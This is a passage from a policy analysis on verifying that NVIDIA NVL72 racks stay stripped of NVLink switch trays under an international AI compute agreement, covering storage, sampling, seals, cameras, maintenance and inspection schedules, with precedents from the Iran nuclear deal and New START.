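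| Switch trays | 9,000, with 18,000 switch chips | Sealed storage in a third country | Destroy the switch chips |
| Cable cartridges | 4,000 | Leave in the racks, or store apart from the trays | Cut them up |
| Network cards, if removed | 90,000 | Sealed storage in a third country | Destroy, and block the PCIe slots |
| Transceivers from the compute trays | 108,000 | Sell, or reuse at sites outside the agreement | The same |

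Storing the parts on site is cheap and avoids an argument about who pays for lost equipment. But it keeps them where a government that leaves the agreement could seize them at once. Seals and cameras there would give the other parties warning but wouldn't slow reinstallation, which might take only a week or two.

**Storage in a third country** puts a border between the operator and the parts. The 9,000 trays would weigh between 162 and 495 tonnes, based on Lenovo's two weight classes. If 20 fit on a pallet, they would fill 450 pallets, which an ordinary warehouse could hold. Each side should put its own seals on the building. The host should have few NVL72 racks of its own, or accept the same inspections, because the stored trays would fit those racks.

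For the same reason, the United States and China should not simply hold each other's trays. Each would then have thousands of spare trays that fit its own stripped racks.

**Returning trays to NVIDIA** would put them with the company best able to tell whether they are genuine and working. But NVIDIA is under American jurisdiction, so China would have little chance of getting its trays back, while the US government could still obtain American ones. NVIDIA could also use returned trays as spares for other customers unless the agreement forbade it.

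**Destruction** prevents anyone from reusing the parts, but China would lose far more than the United States, which could order new switch trays from NVIDIA. Only the two switch chips in each tray need to be destroyed, because other companies could make the rest of the tray. If a pair of technicians needs 15 minutes to open a tray and crush both chips in front of an inspector, ten pairs could destroy the chips in 9,000 trays in about 28 working days.

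Cartridges are simpler to destroy because a cut through the cable bundle is visible and very hard to repair. If the parties want to keep the cartridges usable, they could store them in a different country from the trays, so that a cheating operator would have to recover parts from two places.

Destroying the transceivers from 1,000 racks would waste around $92 million and add almost no delay, since an operator could order more the next day. The transceivers should still leave the site, because technicians could reinstall them within days if the parts were stored in the next room.

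### Counting 9,000 switch trays

For GPUs, Scher and Thiergart propose a registry of chips and inspections that confirm the presence of a random sample. But a missing switch tray is much more serious than a missing GPU. In a group of 1,000 racks, an operator who hid nine of the 72,000 GPUs would gain very little, while one who hid nine of the 9,000 switch trays could restore the full NVLink network of 72 GPUs.

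Suppose that an operator keeps nine working trays and puts nine dummies into storage. An inspector then picks 1,000 of the 9,000 stored trays at random. He misses every dummy only if all nine are among the 8,000 trays he leaves unchecked:

(8,000 ÷ 9,000) × (7,999 ÷ 8,999) × … × (7,992 ÷ 8,992) ≈ 0.35

He therefore has about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one. The same method gives the chances for other numbers of dummies.

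| Dummies among 9,000 trays | Racks the missing trays could restore | Chance that a check of 1,000 finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None on a GB200, possibly part of one on a Vera Rubin | 11% |
| 9 | 1 | 65% |
| 18 | 2 | 88% |
| 45 | 5 | 99.5% |

Sampling is good enough to catch an operator hiding trays for five or more racks, but not one hiding trays for a single rack. The inspector would have to check about 2,550 trays for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of nine dummies, and about 3,600 for a 99 percent chance. He could instead check a new random sample of 1,000 trays every month, for about a 96 percent chance after three months. By then, a restored rack would be more than halfway to the limit of 10²⁴ operations in the MIRI draft.

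Checking every tray is practical if it happens during the removal. Technicians already spend about half an hour on each tray, which gives an inspector time to read the label, weigh the tray and look under the cover. Doing this later in a warehouse, at ten minutes a tray, would take ten pairs of inspectors almost four working weeks. Once the trays are in sealed crates of 20, inspectors check 450 seals on later visits.

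Inspectors can't tell whether a switch tray works by looking at it. Trays sometimes fail, so an operator could hand over nine broken ones, with real chips and genuine labels, and keep nine good ones. The best time to catch this is just before removal, while the trays are still in the rack. An inspector can run the NVLink checks that NVIDIA recommends after a restart, which cover whether every link is active and whether each GPU can reach the others, and add a speed test. The inspector then watches the same nine trays go into the crate. According to NVIDIA's guide, each switch tray also has a management controller "for attestation and recovery", so a signed attestation from the tray might add to the evidence. If a rack isn't working when the inspectors arrive, they should test its trays in another rack.

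Even a perfect check of the 9,000 trays in storage would miss spares the operator never declared, which by the earlier estimate could restore 10 to 20 of the 1,000 racks. The parts register should therefore start from NVIDIA's delivery records and account for every tray as removed, spare, returned or scrapped.

### How Iran's centrifuges went into storage and came out again

The closest precedent is Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers and the European Union, which limited both centrifuges and the pipes that connect them. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, but one machine achieves very little alone. Pipes therefore join many centrifuges into a cascade, which passes the gas from one stage to the next.

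Under the terms set out in UN Security Council *Resolution 2231* (2015), Iran had to remove all excess centrifuges from its main enrichment plant at Natanz and store them in Hall B of the same plant, under continuous monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The terms also list the connecting equipment by type, including pipework, valves, pressure sensors, and the frequency inverters that drive the centrifuges. Iran could take first-generation centrifuges out of storage only to replace failed ones of the same type, one for one, after the IAEA had confirmed each failure.

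The deal required Iran to cut its installed centrifuges from more than 19,000 to 6,104, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says*. World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants* reports that technicians removed 4,112 first-generation machines at about 147 a day, or four weeks' work, but removed the more advanced IR-2m machines at only about six a day. Iran had an extra year to clear the excess equipment from its second plant, at Fordow, and Amano (2017) confirmed in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran* that it met the deadline.

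Fordow also provides the best parallel to a stripped NVL72, because Iran left the machines in place but removed the links between groups of them. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) records that Iran kept 1,044 centrifuges there. Two cascades were spinning, two were idle, and Iran had removed the pipework that could connect these four cascades to one another.

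According to the same report, Iran declared its stock of rotor tubes and bellows, the main moving parts of a centrifuge, and the agency's inspectors checked the declaration by counting and numbering the items. The items then stayed under seal and surveillance. Iran also agreed to electronic seals that report their status, and to daily access to the buildings at Natanz on request.

Counting the declared items did not show that the declaration was complete. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, pointed out that the IAEA could not determine whether Iran had declared all its rotors and bellows. Inspectors would have the same difficulty with undeclared switch trays, though NVIDIA's delivery records would give them an independent figure to start from.

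Iran began to reverse part of the removal in September 2019, more than a year after the United States left the deal. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019), dated 8 September, reports that Iran told the agency that day it would reinstall the piping for two cascades of 164 advanced centrifuges each at the pilot plant in Natanz. Inspectors confirmed the same day that preparations had begun. By 25 September, according to the IAEA's next report under that title, Iran was still working on the piping and was reinstalling centrifuges.

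Iran began reinstalling machines within 17 days of the notice, although the two cascades took longer to complete. The work involved 328 of the thousands of machines in storage, and Iran announced what it was doing. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how well the monitoring would have detected a secret withdrawal. It does show that storing the machines on the same site gave the other governments immediate warning but delayed reinstallation very little.

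Iran treated some other equipment more severely, filling the openings of the core vessel from its Arak reactor with concrete and injecting epoxy resin into the pipework of one cascade at the pilot plant. It stored its advanced centrifuges intact, which affected how long it would need under the deal to produce enough material for a bomb. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated 7 to 13 months, with the lower figure assuming that Iran would reinstall its stored IR-2m machines.

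## Sealing the rack, servicing it and inspecting it again

The baseline record describes a rack on a single day. After the inspectors leave, an operator with nine hidden switch trays could refit them in a day, train for 26 of the 28 days between monthly visits, and remove them just before the next one. In that time, the rack would perform about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, which is more than the MIRI draft allows for further training of an existing model. The inspectors would find the same nine empty slots. To detect this, they need seals on the rack's openings and cameras in the aisles, and both must allow for routine repairs.

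### What to close

Most of the closures below use a loop seal. A wire or optical fibre passes through a hole in the cover and a hole in the frame, and the seal joins its two ends. Removing the cover then requires cutting the loop or opening the seal. No manufacturer appears to sell such covers for an NVL72, so a workshop would have to make them.

| Opening | Closure | Seals per GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|
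| Nine switch slots at the front | One transparent panel, with a steel bar behind it | 2 |
| Spine opening at the rear | A perforated steel panel that lets air through | 2 |
| 18 coolant couplings behind the switch slots | Locking caps, with one cable through all of them | 1 |
| 108 optical sockets on the compute trays | A plug in each socket, and a metal bar across the plugs on each tray | 18 |
| USB, console, display and spare management ports | The same bar, with a gap for the cables that stay | None extra |
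| Optical sockets on the two management switches | Plugs, and a bar on each switch | 2 |

The nine switch slots are adjacent, so one panel about 40 cm high covers them all. The space behind it also needs a metal sheet at the top and bottom, or someone could reach in from a neighbouring slot while a compute tray is out. Technicians can also remove the slots' rails, since Lenovo lists the rail as a separate replaceable part. The operator would then have to find nine sets of rails before refitting the switch trays.

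The rear panel should cover only the area where the cartridges plug in. NVIDIA also places the coolant manifolds and the power bus bar there, so a panel over the whole rear would obstruct every plumbing repair. The caps on the couplings are a second barrier, because a switch tray could not run for long without coolant.

The bar over the network sockets should attach to the compute tray, not the rack, so that a technician can slide the tray out for repair without breaking the seal on its ports.

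This comes to 25 seals per rack, or 25,000 for 1,000 racks. The IAEA has a little over 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities worldwide. The parties should therefore keep the most secure seals for the switch slots, the rear panel and the couplings, which need 5,000 of the 25,000, and seal the trays with something quicker to check.

### How the main seals work

The IAEA's traditional seal is a copper and brass device that Nuclear Engineering International describes as coin-sized. A wire runs through the object being sealed, and a double copper cap snaps onto the seal's base over the wire's ends. According to the IAEA, the cap and base have unique markings on their inside surfaces. An inspector checks the wire and the container, cuts the wire, and takes the seal back to headquarters, where staff check the markings. The seal is cheap to make, but it takes a lot of work to verify and can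 be used only once. The results also come late, and a result that arrives weeks after the visit is not much use if an operator can restore a site within days.

In 2022 the IAEA finished developing a replacement, the field verifiable passive seal, which an inspector can check on the spot with a handheld device. The seal would suit the 18 bars on the compute trays.

The COBRA seal uses a cable made of many optical fibres. The IAEA explains that closing the seal cuts some of the fibres, creating a random pattern. The inspector shines a light through the cable and photographs the pattern, then compares it with a new photograph on the next visit. The agency uses about 2,000 of these seals a year, usually together with metal seals, which cost less and are quicker to fit.

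Electronic seals send light through a fibre loop and record the time whenever someone opens or closes it. Inspectors can read them remotely, and the IAEA links them to its video systems. Electronic seals are the best choice for the switch slots, because inspectors would see in the log if someone had opened and closed the loop between visits. The seals need batteries and a way to send their readings out of the building, and the operator will want to check that no other data is sent with the readings.

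A tamper-indicating enclosure is a housing whose walls show visible damage if someone forces a way in. The IAEA keeps its surveillance cameras in them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that adapting existing methods to AI chips in data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years, with deployment possible in one to three years. It recommends starting with a study of how data centres maintain their machines. Enclosures for whole racks would also need routine checks, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests inspecting a random sample.

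Published accounts seldom give prices for any of these seals. For 1,000 racks, the inspectors' time would probably cost more than the seals.

### What a seal can prove

A seal shows that a rack has been opened but does not prevent it. An operator who openly leaves the agreement can cut all 25,000 seals in an afternoon. Seals are useful only against an operator who wants to cheat while keeping the agreement's benefits, and that operator has a reason to open them without leaving a trace.

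Tests suggest that seals can often be defeated. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, defeated every seal it examined, in times ranging from three seconds to two hours and averaging four minutes. More expensive seals were not reliably better. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) extended the assessment to 198 more seals. The seals came from across industry and government and were used for purposes as varied as cargo, drug tests and consumer products, so the average is a poor guide to any particular IAEA seal. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also mentions reports that seals used in nuclear treaties have been compromised.

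An intact seal is therefore moderate evidence. The evidence is stronger if the switch slots have two seals of different kinds, if inspectors replace the seals regularly so that nobody has years to study one, and if a camera watches the panel. The operator would then have to defeat several systems without a mistake, on nine slots in every rack they wanted to restore.

### How often the racks need repair

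Maintenance is the main practical problem, because compute trays fail and technicians have to remove them. A site with 100,000 GPUs would have more than 1,000 racks. If each of 1,000 racks needs one tray replaced a month, technicians will open racks about 33 times a day, or about 12,000 times a year. The IAEA, by comparison, verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, with a core group of about 275 inspectors covering more than 1,300 sites.

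Published failure data do not show whether one tray a month is right. The closest figures for GB200-class racks come from Prometheus, Meta's large cluster in Ohio. ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), a Russian trade report that relays Meta's data, puts interruptions at about 11 a day for every 8,000 GPUs, down from about 1,000. At the lower rate, 1,000 racks of 72 GPUs each would have about 99 interruptions a day.

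But most interruptions do not lead to a repair. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports that only 3 of 21 faults in a cluster of about 800 GPUs required the vendor to replace hardware. Restarting the machine fixed most of the others within minutes. If the same share applied to Meta's racks, 1,000 of them would need about 14 replacements a day.

Data from other machines give a wide range:

- *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job on about 32,000 GPUs, and blames hardware for 78 percent of them. Counting each compute tray as a server, 1,000 racks would have about 32 hardware interruptions a day.
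- *ReviveMoE* (2026) quotes IBM's hardware failure rate of 2 to 5 percent a month. If that rate applies to each tray, it means 12 to 30 failures a day.
- Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite a study of 1,056 older GPUs in which technicians replaced about 0.45 percent a year. This would be roughly one GPU a day in 1,000 racks, but it leaves out every other part of the tray.

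Thirty-three openings a day is a cautious planning figure, and the real number may be less than half that. Removing the switches should also prevent some failures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of training its own model, attributes most NVLink faults to failed NVSwitch chips. A rack without its switches and unreliable copper spine cannot have these faults, although its GPUs, memory and power supplies will fail as before.

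### Ways to keep repairs possible

Having an inspector attend every repair would be expensive but possible for a few large sites. Removing and draining a tray, then installing and filling its replacement, takes about an hour by the earlier estimates, and checking the seals might take another 15 minutes. For 33 repairs a day, this comes to about 41 hours of inspectors' time, or seven inspectors on duty every day if each spends six hours at the racks. With weekends and leave, the site would need a permanent team of ten or more.

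| Method | Inspectors' work for 1,000 racks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Seal only the switch slots and the rear | Very little, since tray repairs break no seals | The operator could add network connections to a tray |
| Keep inspectors on site | About seven on duty each day | Cost, and the operator's fear of spying |
| Watch repairs by camera | Reviewing footage of about 33 openings a day | A camera cannot see inside a tray |
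| Let the operator apply seals | Checking the seals on the next visit | The operator is alone with the open tray |
| Save repairs for a scheduled visit | One busy period each week or month | Failed trays stay idle until then |

Nuclear inspectors have already had to plan for frequent sealing by operators. When Sweden starts burying spent fuel, staff will seal transport casks almost daily for decades. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) concludes that attending every sealing would overburden the IAEA, and examines seals that operators could apply, verify and remove themselves. Such seals work best when something else confirms what is inside the container. A camera could show which tray went into a rack, but not whether someone had added a radio to the tray beforehand.

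Inspectors can avoid much of this by approving replacement trays in advance. They would check a few hundred spare trays in one session, block the ports, seal the bars and covers, and list the serial numbers. When a tray fails, the operator's technicians swap it for an approved spare on camera, at any hour, without breaking a seal. They put the failed tray in a locked cage, and the inspectors examine it on their next visit before it goes to the manufacturer. At one failure per rack per month, a four-week supply is about 1,000 trays, so the agreement also has to count the GPUs in the spares.

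Waiting for a scheduled visit to repair failed trays loses less capacity than one might expect. In a rack without NVLink, each compute tray works as a separate computer, so one failure disables only an eighteenth of the rack. If every rack loses one tray a month and repairs happen monthly, each failed tray waits two weeks on average, and the site loses about 2.8 percent of its capacity. Weekly repairs would reduce this to about 0.7 percent. Meta already accepts a larger loss for convenience. According to ServerNews, it runs 64 of the 72 GPUs in each Prometheus rack and holds eight in reserve, so over 11 percent of the cluster's GPUs are failed or idle.

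A good arrangement for most sites would combine approved spare trays with weekly visits for anything else. Technicians should never need to open the switch panel for routine work. Some rarer repairs, such as replacing a coolant manifold or the bus bar, require opening the rear panel, and an inspector should attend those. The operator must also be free to break any seal in an emergency, such as a coolant leak, but would then report it within an hour and keep the rack off until an inspector had seen it.

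### Cameras

Data centres already use cameras, and O'Gara and colleagues treat them as a supplement to inspections, which can only be so thorough. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would be more likely to install their own cameras than rely on the operator's. They also propose jointly monitored portals, through which all equipment enters and leaves the building, and expect these to be feasible in less than two years. Portals would work well for switch trays, which weigh at least 18 kg each, but poorly for transceivers, which fit in a pocket.

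Putting two cameras at the front and two at the rear of every row of ten racks would take 400 cameras for 1,000 racks. The IAEA runs about 1,400 worldwide. The 400 cameras would record 9,600 hours of video a day, too much to watch, so the electronic seals should show reviewers which parts to check. If each of 33 daily repairs takes an hour and is covered by two cameras, reviewers have 66 hours of footage a day, most of which they can play at high speed.

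Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator could use AI to replace a live feed with a synthetic one. They recommend placing each camera in view of another and using cameras that hold a cryptographic certificate, so that the viewer can confirm which device recorded the video. They also describe a laser system from nuclear verification that scans the space around an object and detects movement. An operator would then have to deceive the lasers and the cameras at the same time. Cameras that meet the IAEA's standard are not sold commercially, so the parties would have to order them specially or adapt ordinary security cameras.

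To protect the operator's secrets, the cameras should face the panels and not the screens, and the recorder can stay on site in a box with one seal from the inspectors and one from the operator. Inspectors would view only the footage from around the time a rack was opened, with the operator present.

### The repeat inspection

Inspectors should start with the evidence that later steps could disturb.

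1. Check the identity of everyone present, then the seals. Read the electronic logs, compare the fibre patterns with the earlier photographs, and look for scratches or new screws on the panels.
2. Look at the slots. Count nine empty ones through the transparent panel, shine a torch at the back of each, and check the rear.
3. Compare the serial numbers with the baseline record and the list of approved spares. Pick a few trays at random and ask to see them at once, so that the operator has no time to bring them from another building.
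4. Read the link state of each GPU with the inspection program. No GPU should show a completed NVLink connection.
5. Measure the bandwidth between GPUs.
6. Search for added cables and radios. Follow every cable to its end, open a few trays, and sweep the aisle with a radio receiver while the racks are running.

A 2026 criminal case shows why the identity and serial number checks matter. American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald recount the indictment, the men allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers after the real ones had left for China. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test that the equipment works and to check the stickers for tampering. In a stripped rack, a dummy compute tray could hide that the real one was running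 elsewhere with all its links.

The bandwidth test sends a block of data from one GPU to another and times it. In an intact rack, the speed can reach 900 GB/s in each direction. Inspectors should compare these results:

- Two GPUs on different boards in the same tray have to use the connection between the processors, at about 150 GB/s. A much higher figure suggests that NVLink is working. GPUs on the same board share a processor and may be faster, so they make a less useful test.
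- Two GPUs in different trays should reach each other only through the limited port. At 1 megabit per second, one megabyte takes eight seconds. Over NVLink it would take about a millionth of a second.

The inspectors should also run the test just after the removal, so that they can compare later results with a measurement from the same rack. A fast result is strong evidence of a hidden link, but a slow result is only weak evidence that there is none, because the operator could slow the test down. If the operator was allowed to keep the rack's NVLink and removed only the optics, a fast result inside the rack is normal, so the inspectors have to run the test between racks.

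A pair of inspectors might need 20 minutes to check a rack's seals, slots and visible cables, so ten pairs could cover 1,000 racks in about a week. The other steps take longer, so the inspectors would do them on a sample of perhaps 50 racks, chosen on the day. If the operator had altered ten racks, this sample would have only about a 40 percent chance of including at least one of them, so the quick check has to cover every rack.

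### Signs of restoration and innocent faults

With dozens of repairs a day, inspectors will see many things that look suspicious and aren't.

| Sign | Possible innocent cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Broken seal on the switch panel | A knock from a trolley, or an emergency repair | The slots, the electronic log and the video |
| GPU reports a completed NVLink connection | A reading from the wrong rack | The slots, immediately |
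| Driver reports a switch fault | The driver describes missing switches as faulty | Fault codes recorded after the removal |
| Compute tray absent for weeks | Repair by the manufacturer | The locked cage and the repair papers |
| Unknown serial number | A replacement that nobody recorded | The list of approved spares |
| Coolant on a capped coupling | A leaking valve | The cap, its cable and the slot behind it |
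| Lifts, nitrogen and coolant kits in the aisle | Compute tray repairs | The number of kits, and the trays they serve |
| Transceivers arriving at the building | Repairs to switches outside the agreement | The number delivered and where each went |
| Many racks switched off together | A power fault | The power records and the video |

Several of these have happened by accident in ordinary clusters. SAKURAONE's vendor took days to weeks to supply replacements, so a tray missing for two weeks is not evidence of cheating. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, power faults caused most of one group of machine failures. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of 504 B200 GPUs over 55 days, reports that operators sometimes take a machine out of service as a precaution or because it has slowed down, without finding a defect. The service equipment is also ambiguous because technicians use the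 same kits for both kinds of tray.

The fault codes should be tested on a stripped rack before the agreement starts. NVIDIA's driver numbers its error messages, and the switch failures in the *Beam Model Technical Report* appeared as number 149. A stripped rack has no switches to fail, so error 149 there might mean that someone has put one back, or it might be the driver's normal response to finding none.

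Under the agreement, one unexplained opening of a compute tray should prompt a question to the operator, since these trays are opened routinely. The switch panel should almost never be opened, so a single unexplained opening justifies inspecting that rack the same day and its neighbours soon after. Several unexplained panel openings in one week would suggest that the operator is restoring racks.

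### How often to inspect

Seals can reveal only the last stage of restoring a rack, when the parts are installed. An operator could first spend months collecting transceivers or switch trays in another building without changing anything at the racks. The interval between checks should therefore be short compared with the time installation takes.

At a site with 100,000 GPUs and a hidden stock of transceivers, that work takes four to nine days, and removing the transceivers again takes two. If inspectors came on a fixed schedule every four weeks and there were no seals or cameras, the operator would have at least 17 days for training between visits. At three-quarters of full speed, the site would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, nearly three times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

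Irregular visits would help at no extra cost. With a fixed four-week schedule, an operator who needs 28 days to restore the racks, train on them and strip them again could do so between visits. If inspectors instead had a 1 in 28 chance of arriving on any given day, they would still come once every four weeks on average, but the operator would have about a 64 percent chance of a visit during those 28 days.

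Electronic seals that report daily would do much more, because they would reveal the installation on its first day. The other governments would then have at least three days before training could start and about six more before the site matched Llama 3.1 405B. That is too little time for diplomacy, so they would have to agree on the response beforehand, for example that inspectors may require the site to turn off its power while they investigate.

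A reasonable schedule for racks without switch trays would be daily readings, irregular visits about once a month and a full inspection once a year. Monthly visits alone would be enough only if the parties were confident that the operator had no hidden parts. The operator would then have to buy new switch trays, which takes at least two months even with NVIDIA's help.

### Agreeing in advance what counts as removed

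Even if the inspectors find exactly what the baseline record describes, one side may say that the removal was never good enough. Russia made this complaint about the United States under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty let a country stop counting launchers and bombers that it had converted so they could no longer carry nuclear arms.

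The United States converted some of its submarine missile tubes and some of its B-52H bombers. Russia objected that American engineers could undo the work. Restoring a submarine tube would have meant replacing the gas generator that ejects the missile and unbolting a cover. The argument over the bombers was largely about a socket that connects the aircraft to a nuclear weapon. The United States held that its conversions met the treaty's terms, but does not seem to have denied that the tubes could be restored. Possible remedies included filling the tubes with concrete or counting them in the treaty's existing category of launchers without missiles.

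The treaty kept working despite the dispute. *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), found both countries within the limits after they had cut a combined 429 launchers since February 2011. It described the complaints about irreversibility as part of official efforts to create doubts about the treaty. Relations later deteriorated for other reasons, and Russia suspended its participation. FAS's *The Aftermath* quotes American assessments that Russia still avoided any large-scale breach, though it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor.

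A stripped NVL72 invites the same complaint, because its manufacturer designed the parts to go back in. Negotiators should settle these points before anyone removes the first tray:

- Which parts have to leave, and what happens to the rails, couplings and sockets that remain.
- How long restoration may take. Both sides can watch a team restore one rack and time it.
- How a stripped rack counts. It could have a category of its own, between a working rack and a destroyed one.
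- Who decides if one side rejects a removal, and by what date.
- When to review the criteria, since a software update might let a rack run with fewer switches.

The second point will probably be the hardest, because the United States could replace its switch trays much sooner than China could replace its own. The Chinese government could then say, much as Russia did, that the American removals were reversible. If the criteria specify a minimum restoration time rather than the same list of parts for both countries, the United States could meet them by giving up more, for example by destroying its spare switch chips and removing its network cards as well.
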